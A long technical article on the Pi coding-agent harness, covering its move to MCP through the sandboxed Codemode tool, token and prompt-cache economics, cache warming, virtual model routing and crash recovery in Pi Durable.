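*The fastest way to fall in love with Pi* introduces LazyPi, a third-party installer that uses one command to add more than 60 skills, 67 themes, sub-agents, a planning mode, to-do lists and memory. Its home page opens with Zechner's verdict that it is "entirely opposite of what i want Pi to be". His dislike is understandable, because if each of the 60 skill descriptions took up 50 tokens, they would add 3,000 tokens to every request, three times as many as Pi's own prompt and tools. But the installer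 exists because some people like Pi and still want the features it leaves out.

Earendil says that Pi "assumes you know best" and that users should ask it to build what they want or install a package that does it their way. The company publishes more than 50 example extensions to start from, including sub-agents and plan mode.

That is a good answer for experienced users, who know what they want and can tell whether an extension works. It is much weaker for beginners. Pi can write a planning mode for them in a few minutes, but they still have to know that they need one, choose how it should behave and fix it when it breaks. Earendil deliberately leaves these decisions to the user, and some people will reasonably prefer a harness that comes with the decisions made.

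## Why did Pi adopt MCP after rejecting it, and how does Codemode work?

For most of Pi's first year, its developers advertised its lack of MCP support on the home page, and Zechner and Ronacher both wrote posts criticising the protocol. On 29 September 2026, Earendil announced that MCP was now part of Pi's core. Pi uses it through Codemode, which avoids much of what the two had disliked.

### What MCP is for

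A company can let agents use its online service through an MCP server. When a harness connects, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The harness normally adds these definitions to those of its own tools and sends them all to the model. If the model calls one of the server's tools, the harness forwards the call to the server and appends the reply to the transcript. The same server works with every harness that supports MCP, so the company doesn't have to write a separate connection for each.

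Richardson (2026) explained the need for this at the PyData London conference with the example of a customer's ticket in Zendesk, a support service. Richardson wanted to paste in a link to the ticket and ask Claude for help, but Claude couldn't open it without signing in. Richardson didn't want to give Claude the password because that would put it in the model's context. Zendesk also has an ordinary interface for other programs, but its designers didn't build it for agents or try to save tokens. MCP specifies a way to sign in that keeps the password away from the model.

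### The original objections

In *Tools*, Ronacher (2025) complained that MCP uses too much of the context window and that its tools are hard to combine. He suggested doing a GitHub task twice, once with GitHub's MCP server and once with its command-line program, gh, and predicted that gh would need far less context.

In *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, Zechner (2025) measured how many tokens two popular MCP servers for controlling a web browser take up. Playwright MCP's 21 tool definitions take up 13,700 tokens, and Chrome DevTools MCP's 26 take up 18,000, which was 9% of Claude's context window. Both servers are large because they have to suit everybody, while Zechner needed only a few of their functions. He also thought so many tools confuse the model. Connecting several servers uses even more of the context window. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude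 Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results can use more than 50,000 tokens before the agent has read a request.

Zechner replaced the browser servers with four small scripts, which start Chrome, open a page, run JavaScript in it and take a screenshot. Their README is 225 tokens long, an eightieth the length of the Chrome DevTools definitions. When he later needed a site's cookies, he had Claude write another script in under a minute. However, he has to organise and maintain the scripts himself.

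Combining tools is harder when data has to move from one to another. In a shell, the model can send one command's output straight into the next command, or save it in a file, without reading it. With an ordinary MCP tool, the result goes into the transcript first. To copy 100 customer records from one service to another, the model has to receive all 100 and then write them out again as input for the next call. This is slow, uses tokens on each record twice, and risks an error in every record the model copies.

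Ronacher had to guard against this kind of mistake when he converted his blog from one text format to another. He didn't trust a model to rewrite hundreds of posts without changing some of the words, so he had it write one program to convert them and another to compare the old pages with the new ones. He started with ten posts and converted the rest once the differences were small. This let him check the method instead of every page, and the model did about as much work for 150 posts as it would have for 15.

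He allowed one exception, for agents operating unfamiliar web pages. Such an agent has to look at the page before it can decide what to click, so a script written in advance is little help.

Neither Zechner nor Ronacher thought the shell was perfect. Zechner had found in an earlier, very light benchmark that MCP servers and bash tools can both be efficient if their developers take care. Ronacher (2025), in *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools*, listed some of the shell's problems. Models get unfamiliar commands wrong, sometimes struggle to pass a line break to a program, and lose track of programs that stay open. In one test, the agent renamed its tmux session halfway through and then lost track of it.

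Ronacher's solution was an MCP server with a single tool that takes Python code. The server kept the program's variables from one call to the next, and the code could use pexpect, a library for controlling interactive programs. The main part of pexpect has 36 functions, each of which could have become a separate tool with its own definition. Python and pexpect were already in the model's training data, so a few lines of description were enough. Ronacher used the server to debug a crashing C program, which took about 45 seconds. He then had the model save its commands as a script, which repeated the session in under five seconds. He tried the same approach with a browser and cut about 30 tool definitions to one, but the browser version did not yet work better than the Playwright server.

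This was already close to Codemode, 13 months before Pi had it. But Ronacher had put the Python interpreter inside one server, so it could not combine that server's tools with tools from other servers. The interpreter has to be in the harness to do that.

### Why Earendil changed its mind

Earendil says that MCP has improved over the past year, but that this alone would not have justified adding it to Pi's core. Users could already get it from *pi-mcp-adapter*, an extension by an outside developer. Earendil's stronger argument is that the changes MCP needed were useful for other things. MCP works best with an interpreter in which the model can combine tools, and Earendil wanted one anyway so that Pi could use Jev and other models that don't write text.

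An extension also couldn't do the job well with Pi as it was. Codemode requires the harness to track whether the model can call a tool directly or only from a script, and whether to hold back the tool's definition until the model needs it. Pi gave extensions no way to record this, so Earendil had to change the core.

These are good reasons for putting Codemode in the core, but weaker ones for putting MCP there. Earendil admits that once Pi could record how each tool should be available, an extension could have supplied the rest of the MCP support. The deciding reason seems to be that the company wants to influence how MCP develops, and thinks it can do so better by supporting it than by "standing on the sidelines". It particularly wants MCP to work well in small harnesses.

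The timing fits Earendil's stated policy of adopting only proven features. By September 2026, Cloudflare and OpenAI had been offering similar features for months.

Earendil still calls the difficulty of combining tools the biggest problem with MCP, but it now blames the servers, and the harnesses they were designed for, more than the protocol. Many servers are designed for harnesses that put every result into the model's context, so they return short text to save tokens. A model can read text such as "3 open issues, the oldest from May", but a script needs a list with a date for each issue. Earendil wants servers to return such structured data and to describe their tools well enough for a model to find the right one by searching. It compares this to OpenAPI, a standard format for describing what a web service can do.

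Codemode is of limited help when a server is badly designed. If the server returns prose, the script has to parse it or pass it back to the model, which is what Codemode was meant to avoid.

### What happens when the model uses Codemode

Codemode is a tool like read or bash, except that its input is a JavaScript program, which the model writes and sends to Pi in a single tool call. Pi runs the program in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. QuickJS runs inside WebAssembly, a format for running code in an enclosed space with its own memory.

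Ronacher says the limits on this sandbox are intentional. A script has limited memory and no access to the network, files or timers. It can calculate, sort and filter on its own, but to do anything outside the sandbox, it has to call one of Pi's tools or one of the model functions Pi makes available.

When the script calls a tool, Pi runs it and returns the result to the script. The script can use that result in the next call, repeat a call for every item in a list, or start several calls at once. When the script finishes, Pi appends its return value to the transcript as the result of the Codemode call. Intermediate results don't go to the model unless the script includes them in that value.

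Earendil chose JavaScript because small versions of it can run in WebAssembly with reasonable protection. Another language, such as Scheme, would also have worked.

The model also has to find the right tool before writing the script. Pi's built-in search matches only words, so a search for "bug" may miss a tool whose description mentions only "issues". The outside adapter, which is still available, can also rank tools by meaning with a classifier model. In the adapter developer's test with 95 tools, Jev put the right tool first for 10 of 11 requests, while a word search did so for 5. The test is tiny and its developer makes a rival product, but word search has obvious limits once a user connects several servers.

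Codemode is on by default only if the user has set up MCP in Pi's own settings. Anyone else, including people who use the outside adapter, can turn it on by adding `"defaultTools": ["+codemode"]` to the settings or by asking Pi to do so.

### Why the script runs in the harness

Ronacher explains this choice by distinguishing the brain from the hands, which can have different file systems and deserve different levels of trust. The harness is the brain, and it is trusted because it manages the conversation and connects to the model providers. The execution environment is the hands. It runs whatever commands the model generates, so a careful user may put it in a sandbox such as Gondolin, which Earendil develops.

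A bash script runs in the execution environment, where it can combine programs but has no access to the harness's functions. For example, the `cat` command can print the contents of an image file, but the model can't see the picture unless the harness puts it into the request in the provider's format. The harness also has to start sub-agents and collect their results. Ronacher says a command-line program could send requests for these actions back to the harness, but he calls this rather crude.

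Codemode runs on the harness's side, so a script can use all these functions. Codemode still has its own sandbox, because a script written by the model should not have the same freedom as the harness.

The sandbox keeps a Codemode script from bypassing the tools to access the harness's own files or network connection, but it does not make the tools safer. A script can call bash, as one of Ronacher's examples does, and a command that deletes a folder will delete it whether the model calls bash directly or through a script.

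A Codemode script can also store a result in the session transcript, on the harness's side, and a later script can load it. An ordinary script would have to write the result to a file in the execution environment. Codemode's data stays with the conversation even when the tools run on another machine.

### The same bash command, with and without Codemode

When the model calls bash directly, Pi puts only the last 2,000 lines of output into the transcript. It saves the full output in a file, which the model has to open to see the rest. Suppose a test run prints 10,000 lines and the first error is on line 300. The model receives lines 8,001 to 10,000, so it doesn't see that error and needs at least one more call to search the file.

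If a Codemode script runs the same command, Pi gives the script more of the output, as data it can process. The script can look for the first error and return the twenty lines around it.

This is a small advantage for a single test run, because the model could have filtered the output in the original bash command, as models often do. Codemode helps more when the next step depends on the output and needs something that bash can't call, such as an MCP tool.

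Writing a script to process data also requires knowing what the data looks like. Ronacher says agents commonly fetch five or ten items, look at them, and then write a script for the rest. He worked in much the same way when he converted his blog.

### Image models and Jev

Codemode also lets Pi's agent use models other than language models. Pi's library could already generate images, but the agent had no tool for it, so users had to write an extension or have the agent run a separate program that called the library. Now the language model can write a few lines of JavaScript that pick an image model and send it a description. Pi shows the image to the language model and saves it in a temporary file so that bash commands can use it too.

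Separate tools for this would have been easier for the model to call, but their definitions would have taken up context in every session, including the many that don't need a picture.

Jev is useful in a different way. A script can ask it the same question about hundreds of texts, such as whether the writer is angry, and then count the answers or compare their probabilities. Doing this with a language model alone would be tedious and expensive.

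### An example with 335 calls

Earendil demonstrates this on Pi's issue tracker, which Pi can reach through the MCP server of Linear, a software project management service. The user asks Pi to use Jev through Codemode to find the most frustrated people on the tracker. The model writes a script of fewer than fifty lines.

The script first calls Linear to list the open issues and gets 167. It then runs four loops in parallel. Each loop takes the next issue, fetches its comments from Linear, and sends the issue and comments to Jev. Jev is instructed to rate the frustration as none, mild or high, judging only the tone and ignoring how serious the bug is. That makes one call for the list, 167 for the comments and 167 for the classifications, or 335 in all.

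Jev rated 156 issues as neutral and 11 as mildly frustrated. It rated none as highly frustrated. The script sorted the 11 by the probability of high frustration plus half the probability of mild frustration. It stored the full results in the transcript for later scripts and returned the total, the two counts and the titles of the 11 issues.

Without Codemode, the language model would have had to request and receive every issue's comments. If each issue's comments came to 500 tokens, they would add about 84,000 tokens to the transcript, and Pi would send them again with every later request. Codemode replaces them with a script and a short answer, which together use perhaps a thousand tokens. Earendil's claim that the analysis works "without wasting any context at all" is only slightly exaggerated.

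Running four loops at once also saves time. In the last lines of the log, fetching comments took about 0.3 seconds and each classification took about 0.75 seconds. At those speeds, the whole job takes about 45 seconds, while handling one issue at a time would take almost three minutes. A language model that had to handle every step would probably have taken much longer.

The demonstration has weaknesses too. The user asked for frustrated people, but the script rated whole issues, so the answer is a list of issues without names. One of the 11 is a request to add installation instructions to the README, which may not indicate frustration. The language model never received the comments, so it couldn't flag ratings that looked wrong. It would be sensible to have the model read a few of the 11 threads before anyone acts on the list.

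Ronacher ran a similar analysis without MCP. His script called bash once to fetch 100 issues with gh, shortened the long ones, and sent all 100 to Jev at the same time. This supports Earendil's claim that Codemode is useful beyond MCP and shows that a good command-line program can still do the work of an MCP server.

### Similar features in other harnesses

Pi was not the first harness with such a feature, and Ronacher credits Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, with the name. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* defines the pattern as giving the model one tool for running code, which it uses to write a compact plan. *pi-codemcp*, another outside package for Pi, repeats Cloudflare's promise of "an entire API in 1,000 tokens". In *Code Mode*, a talk about Cloudflare's approach, Pai (2026) adds that the sandbox should allow only what the code needs.

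In March 2026, Cloudflare added code mode to its MCP portals, which give an agent access to several MCP servers through one address. Code mode is on by default in all portals, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026). An agent that connects to a portal gets a single tool for running code, however many servers the portal includes.

OpenAI's harness Codex works much like Pi in this respect. According to OpenClaw's *Code mode*, a model in Codex writes JavaScript and passes it to a tool named exec. By May 2026, OpenClaw's developers considered the feature a stable part of Codex.

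OpenClaw runs on Pi's code, but its users can't assume they have Pi's sandbox, because OpenClaw has its own code mode with a riskier default. In May, that code mode used QuickJS, as Pi does. By September, it defaulted to a module of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. OpenClaw's documentation warns that this module "is not a security boundary" and offers QuickJS as the safer option.

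Claude Code added Code Mode on 12 November 2026, six weeks after Pi 1.0. The feature appears in the first line of the changelog for version 2.1.323 (Vonk, 2026, *Code Mode*). Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* describes it as experimental and warns that any release may change or remove it. It is off by default and works only in a terminal, with four of Anthropic's recent models. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to raise a retry limit. Claude writes four lines of code that find the right file, change the limit from 3 to 5 and run the tests. It receives only the file's name and the test output. A script stops after ten minutes unless it can run in the background.

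Anthropic's version changes more of the harness than Pi's. Pi keeps its usual tools and adds Codemode, so the model can still call bash directly. In Claude Code, scripts replace direct calls, and the model receives 3 built-in tool definitions instead of 16.

### How many tokens this saves

The best measurements so far are of Claude Code. Huxiu's *Claude Code新模式来了，不换模型，Token消耗最高砍掉77%* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes two independent tests. The team behind Bicameral, an open-source benchmark, gave six tasks to four models: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It ran each task with each model twice with Code Mode and twice without, 96 runs in total.

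Code Mode did best on a task that required the model to fetch 120 support tickets through MCP, one by one, and add up the refunds. Without it, the tickets added about 54,000 tokens to the conversation. With it, the figure was between 3,500 and 8,800, depending on the model. The results were more mixed elsewhere:

| Task | Total tokens processed with Code Mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add up refunds in 120 tickets | 62–77% fewer | All 16 runs correct |
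| Find duplicate charges in tickets | 40–68% fewer | 3 failures, all with Haiku 5.5 |
| Work on local files, with Opus, Sonnet or Fable | 15–54% fewer | |
| Work on local files, with Haiku | 9% more | One script searched the wrong folder |

The tickets, which the team had generated artificially, followed regular patterns, so scripts searching for duplicate charges could skip repeated passages. This would be harder with tickets from real customers.

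Most of the savings on local files would not carry over to Pi. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the work added more text to the conversation with Code Mode than without it, because the model had to write scripts and sometimes fix them. The total still fell for three of the models because Code Mode removed about 13,000 tokens of tool definitions from the start of each request. Pi's own definitions are far too short for a saving of that size. The ticket task is a better guide for Pi because most of its saving came from keeping the tickets out of the conversation.

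Fewer tokens don't lower the bill by the same percentage. Much of what Code Mode saves is text that the provider has already cached and charges less for. The review site bestagent.dev therefore measured the cost in dollars. It ran three short tasks on real open-source projects, three times each, with Opus 5.5 at Anthropic's list prices:

| Task | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|
| Add a command-line option with tests | $0.45 | $0.35 |
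| Find dead links in 134 Markdown files | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Add a version number to 20 files | about the same | about the same |

The first two tasks also finished about a quarter to a third faster. But all three took less than two minutes, so the test doesn't show what happens over a long session, and it used only one model.

### Where plain bash is still simpler

Code Mode saved nothing on the version numbers because Claude, even without it, wrote one small bash script that changed all 20 files. Most jobs that involve only files and ordinary programs don't need Code Mode either, since a shell can already repeat a command, filter its output and pass the result to another command.

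Docker's *Code Mode*, the documentation for a similar feature in Docker's agent, says that the feature brings no real benefit when a task needs only one or two independent calls. If the model has to read each result before choosing the next step, as on an unfamiliar web page, a script can't make that choice for it.

A person can also run a bash script without an agent, an advantage that mattered to Ronacher in 2025. He could save his debugging session as a file and use it again the next day. A Codemode script depends on Pi's tools and model functions, so it would need rewriting to run outside Pi.

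## How do the other changes in Pi 1.0 save tokens and combine models?

Apart from Codemode, the full-screen default and a new theme that uses the terminal's own colours, Pi 1.0 makes four changes to what Pi sends to models and which model receives it. Three help Pi make better use of the prompt cache. The fourth, virtual models, can lose the cache if an extension switches models at the wrong moment.

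### Why a small edit can be expensive

When a provider processes a request, it calculates numbers for every token that depend on the tokens before it. The prompt cache stores these numbers, known as key-value tensors, and not the text, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. If one word near the beginning of the next request is different, the provider has to recalculate the numbers for everything after that word.

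The order of a request therefore matters. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* puts Claude's tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. The tools and instructions, which a harness is most likely to change partway through a session, come before the whole conversation.

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens without caching, $5 per million to write tokens to the cache and $0.20 per million to read them from it. A 100,000-token conversation history adds $0.02 to the next request if the cache still matches. If it doesn't, the provider has to write the history to the cache again, which costs $0.50, or 25 times as much.

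Pi itself used to have this problem. Its default system prompt contained the current date, so the text changed every midnight and no longer matched the cache. Earendil removed the date in July 2026, in version 0.80.7.

### Adding instructions at the end

Mid-conversation system messages let a harness change its instructions without changing the beginning of the request. As Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains, the harness appends a message with the role "system" at the point where the new instruction starts to matter, so the cache still matches everything before it. A newer version of the page, *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, also covers tools.

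Suppose a session has reached its twenty-first request. The tool definitions and system prompt take up 1,000 tokens, and the conversation takes up 80,000. The user then turns on an extension that adds a database tool and a rule to query only the test database, which together take up 500 tokens. The table compares the two ways of sending that request at Opus 5.5 prices.

| Part of the request, in order | Change at the start | Change at the end |
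|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions and system prompt | 1,500 tokens, cache write | 1,000 tokens, cache read |
| Conversation so far | 80,000 tokens, cache write | 80,000 tokens, cache read |
| New system message | none | 500 tokens, cache write |
| Input cost | $0.41 | $0.02 |

The model receives the same information either way. From the next request on, the new message is part of the history, and the provider can read it from the cache too.

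Pi records these changes in the session's transcript, so they still apply when the user resumes the session later. They also follow the branches of the session tree, so if the user goes back to a message from before the database rule, the rule no longer applies there.

However, an appended instruction is hard to take back. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, which describes the same feature on Amazon's cloud service, advises against editing or removing an earlier system message because doing so invalidates the cache from that point on. The harness has to append another message that cancels the first, which leaves both in the model's context. The method also can't protect the cache from compaction, which changes text located soon after the system prompt.

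It also works only with models that support it, and only if the harness makes no needless changes. Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Pi's release notes, lists several such bugs that Earendil fixed after 1.0. In one, some runs started by an extension changed the system prompt after their first tool call, which broke the cache twice per run. In another, Pi sent a redundant update when an extension listed the same tools in a different order. Neither bug would have stopped the agent from working, so a user might have noticed only a higher bill.

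### Holding back tool definitions

Deferred tool loading keeps a tool's definition out of the request until the model looks for it.

The model starts with a small tool named tool_search. When a task requires something its other tools can't do, the model calls tool_search with a few words, such as "take screenshot". Pi searches the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and gives the model the definitions of the best matches, so it can call them like any other tool. On supported models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Pi adds the definitions to the conversation at that point instead of to the tool list at the start, so the cache still matches.

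By default, Pi makes tools from MCP servers available to Codemode scripts instead of deferring them. These scripts have their own search function. Deferral is for tools that the model should be able to call directly but seldom needs.

With the Chrome DevTools server that Zechner measured, a model that needs only two of the 26 tools would receive about 1,400 tokens of definitions instead of 18,000. Over 50 requests at Opus 5.5 prices, the full set would cost about $0.27 with caching and the two definitions about $0.02. The saving is small because cached tokens are cheap, and the search takes an extra request. Saving space in the context window matters more, because the full set would take up room there for the whole session even with caching.

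But the model can't use a tool it doesn't find. Before version 1.5.0, a search for "peekaboo app" ranked the tool with that name 14th, behind others that only mentioned the name in their descriptions. Searches in Chinese, Japanese or Thai found nothing, because Pi's search recognised only unaccented Latin letters and digits. Earendil has fixed both problems, but it is still better to keep a tool in the request if the model needs it in nearly every session.

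In version 1.0.0, Earendil also shortened Codemode's instructions. The model now receives one line on each function and reads the full reference only when it needs it. According to Pi's changelog, this cut a request to GPT-5.6 with the default tools and Codemode from about 5,300 tokens to 3,300. That is still more than three times the size of Pi's basic prompt and tools, but Codemode needs to keep only a few thousand tokens of tool results out of the conversation to offset the difference.

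### Keeping the cache warm

A matching prompt doesn't help if the cache has expired. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and each request that reads it restarts the timer. An agent that makes a request every few seconds keeps the cache active, but the cache expires if the agent waits twelve minutes for a test suite or the programmer goes to lunch.

Pi can prevent this through cache warming, which means sending a small request with the same beginning before the time runs out. The provider charges the low reading price for the cached text and keeps the text for another five minutes.

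Earendil introduced cache warming in version 0.86.0. At first, Pi used it by default only while the agent was working, for example during a long tool call. Version 1.5.1, released on 9 November 2026, extended the default to the time between runs, when Pi is waiting for the user. Pi can now keep a cache warm for up to 30 minutes, but only if it estimates that the refreshes will save at least as much as they cost. Users can restore the earlier behaviour by setting `"cacheWarming": "streaming"`.

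Whether warming saves money depends on four numbers. Let *r* be the price of reading the cached text and *w* the price of writing it again, both as multiples of the ordinary input price. Let *k* be the number of refreshes during the pause, and *q* the probability that the user returns before Pi stops warming.

Without warming, the cache has expired by the time the user returns, and the next request has to write everything again. The expected cost is *qw*. With warming, the user pays for *k* refreshes in any case, and for one more reading on returning, which comes to *kr* + *qr*. Warming is cheaper if *kr* + *qr* is less than *qw*, or

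*k* · *r* < *q* · (*w* − *r*)

For a 100,000-token conversation with Opus 5.5, for example, *r* is 0.05 and *w* is 1.25. If Pi refreshed the cache every four and a half minutes, it would need six refreshes to cover a 30-minute pause. The left side is 6 × 0.05, or 0.30, and the right side is 1.20 × *q*, so warming saves money on average if the chance that the user returns is above 25%. The six refreshes cost $0.12, and a user who returns saves $0.48 on the next request. These figures exclude the few tokens that each refresh adds, and they apply to a user who returns near the end of the 30 minutes. If the user returns after ten minutes, Pi needs only two refreshes, so warming pays off more easily.

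The result varies a good deal between models because Anthropic's discount for cache reads differs. Fable 5.2 has an input price of $8 and a cache-read price of $0.20, so *r* is only 0.025, and the same six refreshes would save money if the chance of return were above 12%. For Haiku 5.5, *r* is 0.1, according to the software vendor Respan, and the chance would have to be above 52%.

A harness can look up *r* and *w*, but it has to guess *q* because it can't tell whether the user will be back soon. During a tool call it has almost nothing to guess, since the agent will nearly always continue when the tool finishes. This is a good reason to have begun with long tool calls. The twelve-minute test suite needs two refreshes, which cost 0.10 and save 1.20.

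The blogger mempko, in *Your Agentic Workflow's Cache Keepalive Costs 8x Too Much*, reaches a similar rule from measurements of several providers. Warming saves money only if the pause outlasts the cache but ends before the refreshes have cost as much as they save. With Opus 5.5 and a user who is certain to return, the break-even point comes after 24 refreshes, or nearly two hours, so Pi's 30-minute limit is cautious. mempko found that warming saves money with Anthropic and OpenAI, but only time with DeepSeek and Gemini.

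Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, which costs twice the ordinary input price to write instead of 1.25 times. At Opus prices, the extra 0.75 would pay for 15 refreshes of the five-minute cache. Warming the cache through one half-hour pause takes six refreshes, so it costs less than using the one-hour cache. Three such pauses in the same long conversation would take 18 refreshes and cost slightly more.

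OpenCode has a similar feature, but leaves it off unless the user asks for it. According to OpenCode's *Session warming*, the feature sends a request after four idle minutes, repeats this while the session stays idle, and stops after 30 minutes. Pi's default is more convenient, but Pi now spends small amounts of money while nobody is using it. Pi can show the running total on one line of the transcript, and an extension can follow each decision about whether to warm the cache.

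Version 1.5.1 also reduced how much Pi uploads to Anthropic. Pi used to send the whole conversation with every request. It now sends only the new messages, and Anthropic's server continues from its previous reply. If the earlier part of the conversation has changed, for instance after compaction, Pi sends everything again. The older messages still count towards the context window.

### One entry in the list, several models

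Before each request to a virtual model, Pi runs code from the extension that defined the model. The code returns the name of a real model and how much reasoning it should do, and Pi sends the request to that model. The bottom line of the screen shows which model Pi used.

In Earendil's demonstration, the extension Pi wrote for itself used this to divide the work on a short script between two models. Claude Opus planned the script, GPT-6 Luna wrote it, and Jev detected when to switch.

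The idea is that a good plan needs the best model available, but a cheaper model can often follow it. Claude Code's opusplan setting is a fixed version of this division, in which Opus plans and Sonnet carries out the work. In Pi, an extension can choose models by any rule and from any provider.

A classifier suits this job because the extension only has to choose between "planning" and "implementing", and it has to do so before every request. Cloudflare charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev, so sending it the last 10,000 tokens of a conversation costs about $0.0004. At the speed it reached on Pi's issue tracker, Jev would add about 15 seconds over twenty requests.

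### What a switch costs

The larger expense comes from losing the cache, since Luna can't use the numbers that Opus has stored. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, when opusplan switches between planning and execution, the model has to read the entire conversation without the cache on the first request.

A switch to a cheaper model can therefore cost more than it saves. Suppose a router moves a 100,000-token conversation from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, which Respan lists at half the price. Writing the history to Sonnet's cache costs $0.25, while reading it from Opus's cache would have cost $0.02. After that, each request to Sonnet saves about one cent on the history and half a cent on 2,000 tokens of new input. Recovering the extra $0.23 would take about 16 requests, or fewer if the savings on output are large. If the conversation is only 10,000 tokens long when it switches,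 four requests are enough.

So the best time to change models is early, while the transcript is short. Earendil's example fits this well because planning a small script doesn't take long. An agent that reads forty files before settling on a plan has a much longer transcript to hand over.

Switching back can be cheaper because a request to another model doesn't delete the first model's cache. If the router returns to Opus within five minutes, Opus can read the old part of the conversation from the cache and has to process only what Sonnet added. After five minutes, Opus has to process the whole conversation again, unless something has kept the cache warm. If the router switched models every few requests, the user would keep paying to store the same conversation twice.

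LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, can keep a conversation on one model. However, LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* treats switching as less of a concern and advises most users to leave this setting off, because it gives up the savings from sending later requests to a cheaper model. It makes an exception when changing models would alter behaviour the user depends on, as in a long Claude Code session. Coding with Pi is much closer to that exception than to a series of short, separate questions.

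Even changing the amount of reasoning can invalidate the cache. In Claude Code, most models then reprocess the whole history on the next request. Pi avoids this on some newer models, including GPT-6 with an API key since version 1.3.0. An extension that adjusts the reasoning for every request should use only those models.

### When the router is wrong

If Jev detects the change too late, Opus writes some code that a cheaper model could have written, and the user pays a little more. Detecting it too early is worse, because the second model takes over an unfinished plan and has to make the remaining design decisions itself. A mistake in those decisions can affect all the code that follows, and fixing it may cost far more than the router saved.

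The second model also has less information about the plan than the first one did. Until version 1.3.0, Pi passed one model's reasoning to the next as ordinary text. This sometimes led the new model to write its own reasoning into its answers, so Pi now leaves the old reasoning out. Luna would receive Opus's written plan and the files and command output in the transcript, but not considerations that appeared only in Opus's reasoning. If Opus rejected an obvious approach without recording why, Luna may well try it.

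An extension can reduce the risk. For example, it could require 90% certainty from Jev before it switches away from the planning model, or wait until Opus has written the plan to a file. It could also limit switching back to once. Users who are willing to choose the model by hand don't need these safeguards. Choosing takes a few seconds and leaves the decision to someone who has read the plan.

Earendil labeled virtual models experimental in the changelog when it introduced them in version 0.99.0, shortly before 1.0. It demonstrated the router on one short script and did not compare the cost or the resulting code with those of Opus or Luna alone. Users can check the cost with /session, which also reports cache use.

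## How does Pi Durable resume an agent after a crash?

An agent may have worked for three hours and made 200 tool calls when its server restarts. Starting over would waste that work, and repeating a call that sent an email or deployed a program could do harm. Durable execution is a way of running programs that avoids this. Auctor's company blog post *The Agent Is a Workflow That Writes Itself* (2026) describes it as recording a program's progress and, after a failure, resuming only the work that remains.

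Pi Durable runs every model request and tool call as a task that saves a checkpoint before moving on. After a crash, a new process continues each unfinished task from its last checkpoint.

### Storage, conversations and execution environments

An application starts by opening a harness with a storage backend. Pi Durable includes three: memory, SQLite (a database in a single file) and JSONL (a text file with one record per line). Memory storage disappears with the process, so an agent can't resume from it after a crash. A SQLite file on a container's temporary disk may disappear too, so the application needs a disk that outlasts the container.

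Developers can write their own storage for another database, such as Postgres, and Earendil supplies tests for checking that it works correctly. The SQLite and JSONL code doesn't depend on Node, so with a small adapter it also runs on Bun, another program for running JavaScript, or in a Cloudflare Durable Object, a small program on Cloudflare's network with its own storage.

The storage holds conversations, each with its own transcript and agent. The first is called the root conversation. Pi Durable creates it when the application first requests it, and returns the same one after every restart.

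Developers choose the tools, and Pi's usual four are available as a ready-made set. The application builds a new execution environment for every tool call, based on the conversation's working directory, so two conversations in one harness can work in different directories.

Only one process can own a storage at a time. A web page and a Slack bot that use the same agent both have to connect to that process. This keeps recovery simple, because two processes can't both pick up the same unfinished task.

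### A crash at four moments

Pi Durable is a library, so the hosting platform or the operating system has to restart a dead process. The application then opens the same storage and calls `harness.resume()`.

In Earendil's example, a user submits the job "Fix the flaky login test" (a flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails). What happens after a crash depends on what the agent was doing at the time.

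If the process dies after storing the job but before sending anything to the model, the new process finds the unfinished task and sends the request, so the user notices only a delay.

If the process dies while the model is answering, Pi Durable sends the request again. The transcript keeps the partial answer, marked as aborted. The second answer may differ from the first, because the model generates it from scratch. The user will probably pay for both, though the prompt cache makes the second request cheaper if the restart is quick.

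The third possibility is a crash during a tool call that is safe to repeat, such as reading the login code. A tool is safe to repeat if running it twice does no harm, even if the second result is different. Pi Durable runs the tool again and gives the model the new result, which may differ because somebody changed the file in the meantime.

Now suppose the agent has fixed the test and calls a tool that deploys the new version to customers. This tool is not safe to repeat, so after a crash Pi Durable doesn't rerun it and instead tells the model that the call was interrupted. Ideally, the model would then check which version is running before doing anything else. But it could also call the deployment tool again straight away, and Pi Durable would treat that as a new call and allow it.

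Bash is hard to classify in this scheme because some commands, such as listing a folder, are safe to repeat, while others, such as sending an email, are not. A developer who has to give the whole tool one label should call it unsafe, even though the model will then also have to decide what to do after a crash during a harmless command.

Queued messages survive a restart, but anything a tool kept only in the crashed process's memory is lost. A tool that holds a login or a running count in a variable therefore has to save it outside the process or be able to recreate it. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes a similar division for agents on its platform, where saved state and checkpoints survive a restart but timers, ordinary variables and open network requests do not.

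### How a requestId prevents a second submission

A crash can also make it unclear whether the harness stored a submitted job. Suppose a Slack bot sends "Fix the flaky login test" to the harness and the connection drops before any confirmation arrives. If the bot doesn't resend the request, the job may be lost, but if it does, the agent may receive the same request twice.

The bot can avoid this by attaching a `requestId`, such as "job-42", and reusing it when it retries. If Pi Durable already has a submission with that ID, it returns the original, and the bot can wait for its answer. If the first attempt never arrived, Pi Durable accepts the retry as new.

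Each request needs its own ID. The request's text alone isn't enough, because two people may each ask the agent to run the tests, and both may want an answer. For a Slack bot, the Slack message's ID is a natural choice because it stays the same however often the bot resends the message.

Earendil calls this "exactly-once", which is correct for the submission because the agent receives the job once. The term doesn't cover how often a tool acts on the outside world while the agent works on that job.

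### Why a payment may still happen twice

A tool might charge a customer $40 through a payment service and then save the result. If the process dies after the charge but before the save, the storage contains a record that the tool started, but no result. It would contain the same thing if the process had died just before the charge.

The new process can't tell these two cases apart, so neither running the tool again nor skipping it guarantees exactly one payment. Running it again charges the customer twice in the first case, and skipping it leaves the customer uncharged in the second. Saving the result before making the charge doesn't help, because the storage might then show a payment that never happened.

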